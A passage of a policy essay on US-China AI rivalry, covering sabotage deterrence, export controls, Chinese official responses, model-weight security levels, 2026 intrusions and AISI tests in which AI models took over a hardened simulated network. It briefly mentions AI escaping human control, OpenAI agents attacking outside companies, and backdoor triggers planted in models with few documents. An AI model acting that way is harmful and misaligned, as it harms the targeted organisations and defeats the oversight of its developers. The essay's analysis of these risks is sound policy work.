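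Hidden projects cause problems on either timetable. A government cannot threaten a project it has not found. If it only suspects that one exists, it may attack the wrong site, or assume the worst and attack too soon. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Brundage fears that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival could soon neutralise its nuclear weapons.

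James Fearon, in another of the essays, argues that AGI is unlikely to let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. The attack would have to succeed on the first attempt, without a realistic test, against decoys, systems cut off from any network and alternative means of delivery. If he is right, even a country far ahead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear rival. Sabotage would also be less necessary, because a government that cannot lose its deterrent has less to fear from coming second. But leaders would have to believe the argument, and it does not help if the AI escapes everyone's control. Fearon worries more that AGI could help individuals and small groups build weapons of mass destruction, which threats between governments do little to prevent.

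Once sabotage begins, it may be difficult to stop. Mueller notes that the victim of a cyberattack, an assassination or damage to a facility may not know who was responsible. A secret attack reduces the risk of immediate retaliation, but it gives no clear warning, so the victim may repair the damage and continue. The victim might also blame the wrong country or mistake an accident for sabotage. An open attack gives a clear warning but humiliates a nuclear power, which could respond by attacking the saboteur's own data centres or something else.

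### The rules that deterrence needs

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think threats need some communication to work. They want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, to build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to make those sites more transparent, possibly with inspections. Each country would benefit from these steps even if the other remained an enemy, and none of them requires a ban on superintelligence.

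Two governments that rely on sabotage to deter each other still need some shared rules. They need a common idea of which projects are intolerable, and a country with a harmless project needs some way to prove it. Much of the evidence would be the same as for a verified slowdown. Deterrence can therefore replace the promise to slow down, but not most of the checking that makes such a promise hard to agree on.

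Vaynman and Volpe think traditional arms control is unsuited to AI and propose a more limited set of rules. Leading states and companies would form a cartel to make military systems recognisable, for example through special hardware or watermarks that others could verify. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from profitable markets. This might reduce the fear that every civilian data centre conceals a weapon, but it would leave a civilian project free to build superintelligence.

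The alert channel that Trump and Xi agreed on would help with one of the simplest cases. If a data centre in either country suddenly failed, that country's government could ask the other about the cause before retaliating. It would still have to decide whether to believe the answer, and neither government would have learned what the other will tolerate.

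## Export controls as an obstacle to cooperation

Amodei wants the United States to hold China back with export controls and also to coordinate with it on safety. Critics in both countries think the controls undermine coordination, because no government will readily accept limits on its AI from a rival that is openly trying to keep it behind. Defenders reply that China will accept limits only if the United States has something to offer or withhold, and that chips are among the most valuable things it has.

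### Beijing's answer

China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September essay within two days. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Castillo and Chan's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

The commerce ministry had made a similar complaint three days before the essay appeared. Responding to US claims that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale, a spokesperson called distillation a normal technique and accused the United States of seeking technological hegemony and a monopoly of computing power. *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that in the same statement the ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States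 acted against Chinese companies, but said China was willing to hold the AI talks that the two presidents had already agreed on.

The Global Times, a nationalistic state newspaper, was harsher. It called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to curb China's AI and exclude China from global governance. But its editorial, quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), also warned that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology commentator Xiang Ligang found Amodei's position contradictory because Amodei admits that global pacing needs China's cooperation but still wants to widen the American lead over China.

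In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, also for the Global Times, Qi (2026) quotes Chinese analysts who see little difference between Amodei and the officials who reject a slowdown. One of them, Ma Jihua, expects every company to want the others to slow down while it keeps going. A state newspaper chose these analysts, so their comments are better evidence of what Beijing wants people to hear than of what Chinese experts believe. In the United States, Karpf and Sacks have made much the same charge about motives, and lifting chip controls would not answer it.

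Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, had set out terms for talks at the end of August. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), it wanted the United States to prove that American AI companies are subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. It also wanted the parties to agree on how to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition. Agreeing on this would be difficult for chip controls, because Washington defends them as a security measure and Beijing regards them as competition.

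### Chinese views on slowing down

The official reaction does not reliably reflect what Chinese specialists think about a slowdown. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Zhuang and Matt Sheehan (2026) found more scepticism than rejection. Many people in China's technology and policy circles doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. In conversation, some influential members of the AI policy community said they were increasingly worried about the risks of frontier AI and interested in pacing as one response.

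In June and July, Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had said that safety might require slowing down. Some Chinese media covered these statements, but the Chinese government did not respond. It did respond to Amodei's essay, which combined the same idea with support for tighter chip controls and warnings about the Chinese Communist Party. Zhuang and Sheehan explain that when a policy proposal comes with an attack on the Party, the Party will answer the attack.

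This contrast is some of the best evidence that efforts to hold China back hinder cooperation, but other factors could help explain it. The September essay attracted much more attention than the earlier statements, and it came out a few days after the distillation accusations, when Beijing was already angry.

Chinese academics had criticised Anthropic's June call for the option of a pause on other grounds, which freer trade in chips would not address. In Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), five researchers argue that companies could train models secretly in private data centres, and that AI would pass through several generations while diplomats negotiated. They also distrust Anthropic's ties to the US government. The company refuses to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans, but it had reportedly sent six engineers to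 help the National Security Agency use its Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations.

Some Chinese officials and scholars support cooperation, at least in general terms. Castillo and Chan report that the head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Zhou Mi, of the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, told Qi that no country can handle AI's challenges alone and that the major economies need to coordinate, but neither of them was endorsing a slowdown.

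Others worry about where cooperation might lead. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts an exchange in Beijing in which an American mentioned how slowly Washington and Moscow came to cooperate on nuclear risks after 1962. His Chinese counterpart replied that it had turned out badly for the Soviets. To someone who thinks this way, an agreement with a stronger rival may look like a step towards defeat, even if its terms are fair.

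### The security dilemma

Political scientists call it a security dilemma when a country's efforts to protect itself make its rival less safe. The rival then protects itself too, which makes the first country feel threatened, and both may end up less secure even though neither wanted a conflict.

Chip controls fit this pattern fairly well. Washington restricts chip exports to China because it fears what China could do with the most capable AI. Beijing sees that a rival can cut off a vital technology, so it builds its own chip industry and restricts exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. Washington can then point to those restrictions as proof of hostility. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Castillo and Chan that each country wants to stop the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it. She wondered what cooperation on frontier safety could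 look like while the United States was restricting China's access to frontier compute.

China would probably have built much of its chip industry even without export controls. Its drive for a domestic supply chain began long before the United States restricted AI chips, according to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025). Beijing also understands Amodei correctly. In a passage that Global Times quoted, he wrote that his measures could slow China enough to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. Better communication can help when a government misunderstands a rival's intentions, but it can't do much here because Amodei stated his plainly.

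Selling chips may not reassure China either. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, once described chip exports as a way to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Ideas Letter's *The People’s Republic of Techno-Optimists* reports that this reminded people in China of the Opium Wars, in which Britain forced the country to open its markets.

### Critics outside China

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by the technology analyst Paul Triolo, argues that the controls have blocked progress towards international rules for safe AI. When Triolo wrote in mid-2025, the United States had already blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organisations, which made it harder for them to attend international conferences, including those where researchers discuss safety.

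Triolo also worries about war. If Beijing thought that American companies were close to artificial general intelligence and were using chips made in Taiwan to get there, it might move against the island when it otherwise would not. The less the two governments talk, the more likely either is to misjudge how far ahead the other is.

He recommends direct talks on advanced AI and including Chinese companies in industry safety groups. The United States could also relax controls on inference chips to build confidence. He further suggests that all companies should eventually publish their model weights, but this is harder to reconcile with safety because the two governments could then do little to keep dangerous models from terrorists.

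Triolo's own account also shows that the controls are not the only obstacle. When AI scientists and safety researchers from several countries, including China, met in Singapore in 2025 to agree on research priorities, none of the leading Chinese AI companies attended. He thought the Chinese government's position was still unclear.

The controls also make the United States more cautious about what it shares. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of mechanistic interpretability, which studies the inner workings of AI models to find out whether they are safe. In a few cases this research has inspired more efficient designs. Developers short of chips would benefit most from these, so the United States could weaken its own controls by sharing safety research.

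Sebastian Mallaby, of the Council on Foreign Relations, favours an agreement on AI safety because he thinks export controls have failed. He visited several Chinese cities before publishing his argument in the New York Times in April 2026. According to the summary in *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China* (2026), he called the AI race a dead heat and said Chinese companies had got round the controls by renting data centres abroad. The Wire China reports that he wants an agreement like the nuclear agreements of the Cold War.

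Mallaby's argument is weaker if the controls do slow China down, since the United States would then have an alternative to an agreement. Triolo's warning about Taiwan would be more serious in that case, because a government that is falling behind has more reason to act before it is too late. If the two countries are level, a truce would also preserve the balance of power, according to an article in Lawfare, because both would obtain transformative AI at about the same time.

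### Controls as something to trade

In Fortune (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong compare the rivalry to a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to share the stag, and will join the hunt if he trusts the other to stay. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by cheating even if the other cooperates, so trust is not enough. If the rivalry is a stag hunt, export controls that damage trust may prevent an agreement both countries want. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, China will need a reward for slowing down or a penalty for refusing.

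Salib takes the second view when he proposes to trade throttling for pacing. A former US arms control official writing for the Council on Foreign Relations also doubts that goodwill would be enough. He recommends talking to China while keeping it under maximum pressure, because Beijing has long wanted a dialogue on AI safety but is reluctant to make robust commitments or keep them.

Miles Brundage and Grace Werner proposed in *America First Meets Safety First* (April 2025) that Trump strike an "AI deal" with China. They hoped that his taste for deals based on shared interests would make this easier. They did not suggest that he offer China chips in return for restraint. They thought export controls had slowed China's progress but would only delay its getting very powerful AI, because China has plenty of skilled engineers and the United States cannot keep it short of compute forever.

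They propose that the two countries keep competing but agree on guardrails to prevent either side's AI from causing a catastrophe. The United States would assure Beijing that it does not intend to use AI to destabilise the Party's rule. Each country would verify the other's commitments, probably by tracking compute, and they could model this on the Cold War's Joint Verification Experiment on nuclear testing. In the meantime, the United States could show good faith by fixing security flaws in widely used open-source software.

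Brundage and Werner wanted to move quickly, before China put its full industrial strength into AI. They feared that if the Chinese Communist Party came to see American AI as a threat to its survival, it might cut corners on safety or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan. China could also build a data centre of 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster than the United States could. The weak point of their plan is the reassurance it offers the Party, a promise never to use AI to stir up dissent, because inspectors cannot verify that promise the way they can count chips.

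Trust and bargaining power can both matter, as a simple condition shows. Let G be what China would give up by slowing down, S the safety it would gain from American restraint, and R the value of any relief from controls that the deal offers. Let q be the chance, in Beijing's eyes, that the United States would keep its side. China should accept when

q × (R + S) > G

The table uses invented numbers, with S at 20 and G at 25.

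| US policy | R | q | q × (R + S) | Does China accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0 | 0.9 | 18 | No |
| Moderate controls, with relief on offer | 20 | 0.8 | 32 | Yes |
| Moderate controls that are not negotiable | 0 | 0.8 | 16 | No |
| Severe controls, with relief on offer | 40 | 0.4 | 24 | No |

Tighter controls make relief from them more valuable, but they may also convince China that the United States will never keep a deal. The third row is closest to Amodei's plan, which does not offer to relax the controls. In that case, the controls can't produce an agreement, though they may still gain time. Good verification would raise q without changing the controls.

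Relief from export controls will also become less valuable to China as Chinese chips improve. The Carnegie Endowment commentary says that Beijing had already signalled it would make customers keep using Huawei's chips and let foreign ones fill the gaps. A government that means to trade its controls for an agreement should therefore do so fairly soon, though it will be reluctant to trade them at all if it wants to keep its lead.

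### The record of 2025 and 2026

If export controls mainly destroy trust, Beijing should pull back from talks when the United States tightens the controls and become more willing to talk when it loosens them. If they mainly create bargaining power, Beijing should offer concessions to get relief, and have less reason to offer any once it has the chips.

| What the United States did | What trust predicts | What bargaining power predicts | What followed |
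|---|---|---|---|
| Banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 | China refuses to cooperate | China offers concessions for relief | China restricted minerals, then agreed to a trade truce in October without getting chips |
| Allowed sales of the stronger H200 in December 2025 | Talks become easier | China has less reason to concede anything | By May 2026 the two governments were considering a dialogue on AI safety |
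| Accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation in September 2026 | China cancels the talks | China offers concessions to avoid penalties | China threatened countermeasures, offered to talk, and agreed to the alert system later that month |

The strongest version of the trust argument fails because China kept talking while important controls remained in force and Washington was threatening more. The months after the H200 decision fit a weaker version quite well. But Thorbecke (2026) points out in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that official safety talks had stopped for about two years before the new dialogue. That pause spanned a change of US president and a trade war, either of which could explain it as well as the chip controls can.

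The bargaining argument has hardly been tested. According to the Carnegie Endowment commentary, Trump won the October truce without offering chips, then let China buy the H200 six weeks later and apparently got nothing from Beijing in return. China showed by restricting rare earths that export restrictions can be useful in a trade dispute, but neither country traded its restrictions for limits on AI.

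The two governments may also have been responding to AI itself. Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do in April 2026, a month before Trump and Xi met in Beijing, and OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on outside companies in July. Similarly, according to a Brookings commentary, each government had its own reasons for thinking the 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons was sensible, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it. That agreement came two years after the first major chip controls, so the controls evidently don't prevent a narrow commitment that is in both countries' interest.

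China's confidence may also affect its willingness to cooperate. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) find that Beijing's balance between control and growth shifts with how it sees its technological position and economy. If Beijing regulates more readily when it feels strong, export controls that succeed in keeping China behind could make it less willing to slow down, even if it trusted the United States completely.

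Three episodes are too few to show which of these explanations is right. The United States has restricted advanced chips throughout the period, so nobody knows whether talks would have gone further without the controls. China's willingness to talk is also weak evidence that it would accept limits, since talking requires little of China and an alert system doesn't slow its AI. Thorbecke would keep safety talks separate from the economic contest, which might protect a hotline from the next trade dispute. A slowdown is harder to separate from that contest, because it would require China to give up some of the progress that the controls are meant to prevent.

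The United States could learn more by explicitly offering to let China buy a fixed number of advanced chips if China put them in data centres open to inspectors and accepted limits on what it trained with them. China's answer would show how much it values the chips and whether it trusts the United States to keep supplying them. When Trump allowed the H200 sales, he asked for 25% of the revenue rather than inspections or limits on training.

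## Whether AI companies can keep their models from being stolen

The United States can use its lead for safety work or bargaining only while the lead lasts, and much of that lead consists of files. A data centre's owner would notice if its chips were stolen, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so its developer may never learn that a rival has it too.

### What a thief gets

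Stolen weights give a rival the leader's best model at once, although a rival short of chips can run it only on a small scale. The rival could still train away the safeguards and use the model for its own AI research. But it would struggle to train a successor without the people who built the model and know which experiments failed, and the stolen model would soon be out of date.

But some dangerous uses need very little compute. In a British test described below, an AI agent took over a simulated company network for $168. A chip shortage therefore does much more to protect the leader's advantage in business and research than to protect people from hacking with a stolen model.

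Rivals can also steal a company's research methods, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines how to protect them. A rival that steals these methods still has to train its own model, so the theft shortens the company's lead without ending it. But the rival can keep using the methods in every later model. At the rate of algorithmic progress that MIRI assumes, a rival whose methods were a year out of date would gain about as much from stealing the current ones as from tripling its stock of chips.

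Methods are also harder to guard than weights. If the weights fill one terabyte and the company lets no more than ten gigabytes a day leave the data centre, a thief would need at least 100 days to send them out over the network, which gives the company time to notice. (The limit is harder to set where the data centre also serves customers, because their answers have to leave it too.) But a research idea may fit into a few lines of code, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone can pass it on in a brief conversation or read it off a screen. They identify 44 ways to steal such ideas, many of which involve people rather than computers.

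### What China would want to steal, and why

Andrew Lohn, who leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a US congressional commission in April that China's reasons for stealing AI had been limited until recently but were growing (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026). He thinks the best models now give whoever has them an advantage in hacking. Holding back a dangerous model gives defenders time, but it also makes the model more tempting to steal. Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from the public, so China could learn what Mythos could do only by stealing it. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of unpatched flaws in other people's software, which a spy agency might want as much as the model.

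Lohn warns that China may not want exactly what American companies want. American companies prioritize the race to artificial general intelligence over almost everything else, while Chinese developers try to reach as many users as possible with cheap, freely available models that are good enough. China blocks American AI services, and by April it had bought none of the chips the United States had recently allowed it to buy. Its leaders may fear that the United States could cut off foreign technology in a crisis, or that American models reflect their designers' views. They may also fear hidden triggers, which researchers have planted in models using as few as 250 documents. A thief could not easily rule out such a trigger in stolen weights.

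These are good reasons not to run a Chinese ministry on a stolen American model, but much weaker reasons not to steal one to study it, hack with it or learn how its developers trained it. Lohn himself notes that China is already trying to acquire the technology. The government has tempted or coerced AI researchers into coming to China, and companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of chips and copied American models through distillation.

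Lohn also thinks AI developers are unusually exposed. Many are young companies with little experience of espionage, and they make money by giving enormous numbers of people access to their technology. Chinese hackers took intellectual property from American technology giants as early as 2009. After Presidents Obama and Xi reached an agreement on economic espionage in 2015, some hoped that China would stop stealing for commercial gain, but Lohn hears less of that optimism today.

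The thief's shortage of experienced staff may matter less in future. Lohn gives the example of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Stolen blueprints are not enough to build one or keep it running, because much of the necessary knowledge is in engineers' heads. But AI agents work best with a lot of written information, so companies are now writing such knowledge down. AI developers use agents heavily in their own research, and hackers who steal those records could learn what they once had to hire people to find out.

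### Five levels of security

In a 2024 RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed the scale that most specialists use. The scale ranks a developer's defences by the strongest attacker they could probably stop. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimates which attackers could use each one, according to a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

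| Security level | Strongest attacker that the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations |
| 5 | The same agencies when the theft is a top priority |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for the highest security level, describes attackers with state infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public. Levels 4 and 5 differ mostly in how much effort the attacker makes. A state that spies on thousands of companies will give up on most of those that resist, but it is less likely to give up on the one that has announced the world's most powerful AI and is using its lead to slow down. Level 3 might be enough to keep a model from criminals and terrorists, but to keep it from China, a government that relies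 on a lead probably needs level 5 in place before the lead is most valuable.

No company publicly states which level it has reached, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. She says developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own computers and laptops, though she expected them to confine the weights to data centres. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets a target of reaching level 5 by 2028 or 2029, starting with the buildings, hardware and staff that developers have to plan years ahead. It is therefore very unlikely that any developer has reached level 5 in 2026, which fits the research Bengio and colleagues cite on the weakness of AI data centres. The public record doesn't show whether the best companies are at level 2 or level 4.

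### Two incidents in October 2026

In October, AI agents from the security startup Cathedral broke into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), which relies on reporting by The Washington Post, says they got in through flaws in third-party sales and administrative software. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) adds that the exposed data included some customers' contact and account details.

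Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, but said the agents had not reached its model weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude. It had noticed part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and blocked the access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and breaking the rules for outside researchers who look for flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Both companies have an interest in their version. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Cathedral had raised $160 million to develop AI for US military cyber operations, according to OECD's *AI Military Cyber Startup Cathedral Launched with $1.4 Billion Valuation* (2026).

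The intrusion doesn't show that Cathedral, or anyone else, could have taken the weights, which a developer should keep far away from its sales software. It is more worrying for Anthropic's research methods, because staff discuss ideas in meetings and messages. A foreign agency could also use information about salaries and job offers to decide whom to recruit. Anthropic's competitors may be no better protected. Alex Stamos, head of security at another AI company, called connecting outside applications to company systems an enormous problem for everyone.

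In the other incident, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9 whom they accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, as TechSpot reported that month. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had gained access to model weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng, and the arrest does not establish that anyone stole anything. If the accusation is true, the device could have captured plans and perhaps research ideas, though not weights, and securing the company's computers would not have prevented that.

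Neither case involved a confirmed attack by a foreign state, so they provide little evidence of how often such an attack would succeed. A state could combine the two approaches, using hackers to map the company and an insider to get around its strongest defences.

### What AI changes for attackers and defenders

Attackers can now use AI to do some of their work. Lohn describes a Chinese operation that used Anthropic's models against real victims, with about twenty AI models doing different jobs. Its techniques were ordinary, but the AI could try a great many of them. Companies usually rely on several layers of defence, expecting each layer to stop intruders who get through the one before. Lohn thinks this strategy fails against an attacker that probes constantly and learns where the weaknesses are.

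The most striking evidence of this skill comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Zero Energy is a simulated network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI gave it strong security controls and deliberately left no way in. Two OpenAI models still took it over in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, AISI had reported the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended network.

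Each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no network passwords. It had to obtain a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems, without being told how. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429.

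The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human or AI defenders were watching the network. A Windows feature that makes passwords harder to steal was also off, because it did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked recent patches, and a setup mistake let the models pretend to be inside the network from the start. Real networks are also larger and usually depend on cloud services. But AISI notes that more money, better supporting software or a human guide could have made the models more effective.

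Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a more mixed picture. In tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed between 14% and 17% in each of these groups. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, "Elite". The best defences could therefore still stop an AI working alone, at least for now. But a foreign agency could combine AI with human hackers, informants and time.

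It is less clear whether AI will eventually help attackers or defenders more. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that attackers currently have the advantage. Alexander Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) explains that an AI agent can tell when a break-in has worked but can't easily tell when a defence has. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas a bad repair can shut down the defender's own systems. People therefore have to approve many defensive steps that attackers can leave to AI.

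Software patches can also help attackers, who can study a newly published patch to find the flaw it fixes and then attack everyone who has not installed it yet. Lohn thinks AI will help them do this faster. He also thinks AI could help defenders, because most major intrusions began with simple failures, such as default passwords, that AI could find and help people fix.

In April, Lohn considered the danger more hypothetical than real. By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attacks involved no new weaknesses. AI had mainly made them faster, cheaper and more persistent, partly because capable open-weight models now cost little to run. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts the cost of one long AISI test at about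 $85 with an Anthropic model and $1.19 with a DeepSeek model.

Frontier developers have one advantage over other companies because they get the strongest hacking AI first. In AISI's earlier network test, open-weight models were about seven months behind the best closed ones. A developer could use those months to attack its own network repeatedly with its newest model and repair the weaknesses it finds before outsiders have anything as good. The cost would be trivial for a large company. This defense works only if the developer makes the repairs quickly and nobody has stolen the model.

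### The price of the strongest security

A slowdown on Amodei's timetable would begin by 2027, but *SL5 Standard for AI Security* forecasts the strongest protection for 2028 at the earliest. Some of its 43 controls require new buildings or specially made hardware, which a company cannot get quickly even by spending more. A government that begins to slow its companies in 2027 would therefore have to rely on weaker security for the first year or two, unless it had started work on the stronger protection well before then.

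Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work on security levels, proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States start a national programme now. It would cover hardware, software, staff and facilities, and give the government the option of protecting AI even from the most capable states if that became strategically important. This is sensible because nobody can create the option at short notice, but the government would still have to persuade companies to use it.

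The largest drawback may be slower research. To protect their methods, companies have to let each employee see only what the job requires. A team that discovers a better way to train models might then be unable to tell other teams. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the top security levels could also require isolated buildings, intensive background checks, and restrictions on travel and working from home. Some of these steps would need government help. They could also drive away the foreign researchers whom Lohn wants the United States to attract.

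A rough example suggests that the new rules could be worth adopting even if they slow the leader substantially. If they reduce the leader's speed by a tenth for a year, a nine-month lead shrinks to 7.8 months. But if they also lower the monthly theft rate from 0.2 to 0.05, the expected delay in the earlier calculation still rises from 4.2 months to about 6.5. The slowdown is even less of a drawback for a government that wants its companies to slow down anyway.

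The calculation is different for a single company, which bears the whole cost while its American competitors carry on at full speed. Lohn therefore favours specific, mandatory standards for large developers. California's AI safety law already defines large developers partly by annual revenue of at least $500 million, and he thinks such companies can afford the expense. He considers the security rules in the California and New York laws too general. If Congress won't pass a federal law, he suggests an agency might issue security directives, as the government already does for pipelines and railways.

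He also thinks that before Congress gives developers public money, energy, water or relief from regulation, it should demand assurances that they can protect their technology. Otherwise Americans would pay for the technology and China would share the benefits. This would let Washington improve security without creating a new regulator, but only at developers that want something from the government.

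### A sealed project is harder to check

The strongest security conflicts with international inspection. An agreement to slow down requires each country to know what the other is doing with its chips. But Level 5 requires a company to keep foreign agencies away from its buildings, staff and computers, and an inspector from China would be the kind of person it was meant to exclude. Even Amodei's embedded evaluators, who would mostly be Americans, would give spies more people to try to recruit.

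If the United States moved its best researchers to a guarded site and restricted their travel, China could not easily tell whether the aim was to prevent theft or to pursue superintelligence in secret. MIRI wants to ban data centres in bunkers for this reason. If states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, China might feel it had to act before the site was finished.

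The severity of the conflict depends on what the agreement covers. Inspectors can count chips or measure a site's electricity supply without learning how a company trains its models. They could also test a finished model by giving it tasks, without removing the weights from the company's computers. But they may need to know more about a large computation to confirm that it is not a forbidden training run, and they would have to see the research itself to enforce a ban on certain kinds of research. MIRI's treaty would limit how tightly companies could guard their work, while a hotline is compatible with almost any level of security.

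An agreement between the United States and China to slow down also needs good security. If a third country or a criminal group could steal their best models, each would have less reason to keep its promise. Each would want the other's weights protected from third parties, but perhaps not from itself. They might therefore cooperate on protecting models from terrorists while continuing to spy on each other, though the United States would be reluctant to share defences that also keep out its own agencies.

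Companies are designing the data centres of 2028 and 2029 now. Inspectors could work more easily in buildings with a separate area for their instruments, outside the part that holds the weights. Including such an area in the plans would be much simpler than opening up a sealed building after two hostile governments had reached an agreement.

### What would show that a company can resist a state

A long period without a known theft is weak evidence that a company can protect its models. Certification that the company fully meets a security standard is stronger evidence, but the standard may not cover the method an attacker uses. The most convincing evidence would come from realistic attacks by outsiders who stand to gain if they succeed.

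The United States could test an AI company's security by asking one of its own intelligence agencies to try to steal a harmless file from the company. The file could be the size of a model's weights and stored beside the real ones with the same protection. The agency would need permission to use secret software flaws, approach employees, tamper with equipment before delivery and enter buildings. It should have many months, because a foreign state would. The test should also record whether the company noticed, since a leader that knows about a theft can at least stop relying on its lead.

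One failed attack would not be enough, because it would let the testers rule out only success rates above 95%, with 95% confidence. Ten independent failed attempts would let them rule out rates above about 26%. Real attempts are not fully independent, and the agency's methods may differ from China's, so even these figures are too favorable to the company. A useful standard would still be demanding. Limiting the chance of theft to 20% over two years would require a monthly rate of about 0.009, less than a fifth of the lower rate in the earlier calculation.

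The tests would also have to use the newest hacking models, including unreleased ones. GPT-6 Astra could have breached a network that had withstood GPT-5.6 Sol, so a certificate based on the older model could have given false assurance. Developers would therefore need to repeat the tests with each major model. They could tell the government exactly what failed but publish only the overall result, so that the report did not help thieves.

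## How far behind rivals are, and how they copy without stealing

A developer that guards its weights perfectly can still lose its lead. Rivals read its papers, hire its former employees, make the same discoveries themselves, and train their own models on its models' answers. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best publicly available American ones. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the full gap is probably larger.

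### How many months

Epoch AI combines the results of many standard tests, or benchmarks, into a single index, on which every frontier model since 2023 has been American. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses its own tests in five domains and evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. On July 16 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which prompted new estimates, including Nathan Lambert's in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* and thezvi's in *On Kimi K3*. Britain's AISI had also estimated how far open-weight models trail, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

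| Source | What it compares | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI, in The Decoder | Open-weight models and the frontier | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |
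| Lambert, in Interconnects | Kimi K3 and the frontier, July 2026 | 3 to 5 months |
| thezvi | Kimi K3 and the closed frontier, July 2026 | At least 4 months, probably about 6 |

Some observers think China no longer trails the US. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index concluded the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*.

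But a small difference in scores can hide a large difference in ability. Suppose one model's odds of solving any given task are ten times another's. On an easy test where the stronger model solves 99% of the tasks, the weaker one solves about 91%, so they look nearly equal. On a harder test where the stronger model solves half, the weaker one solves only about 9%.

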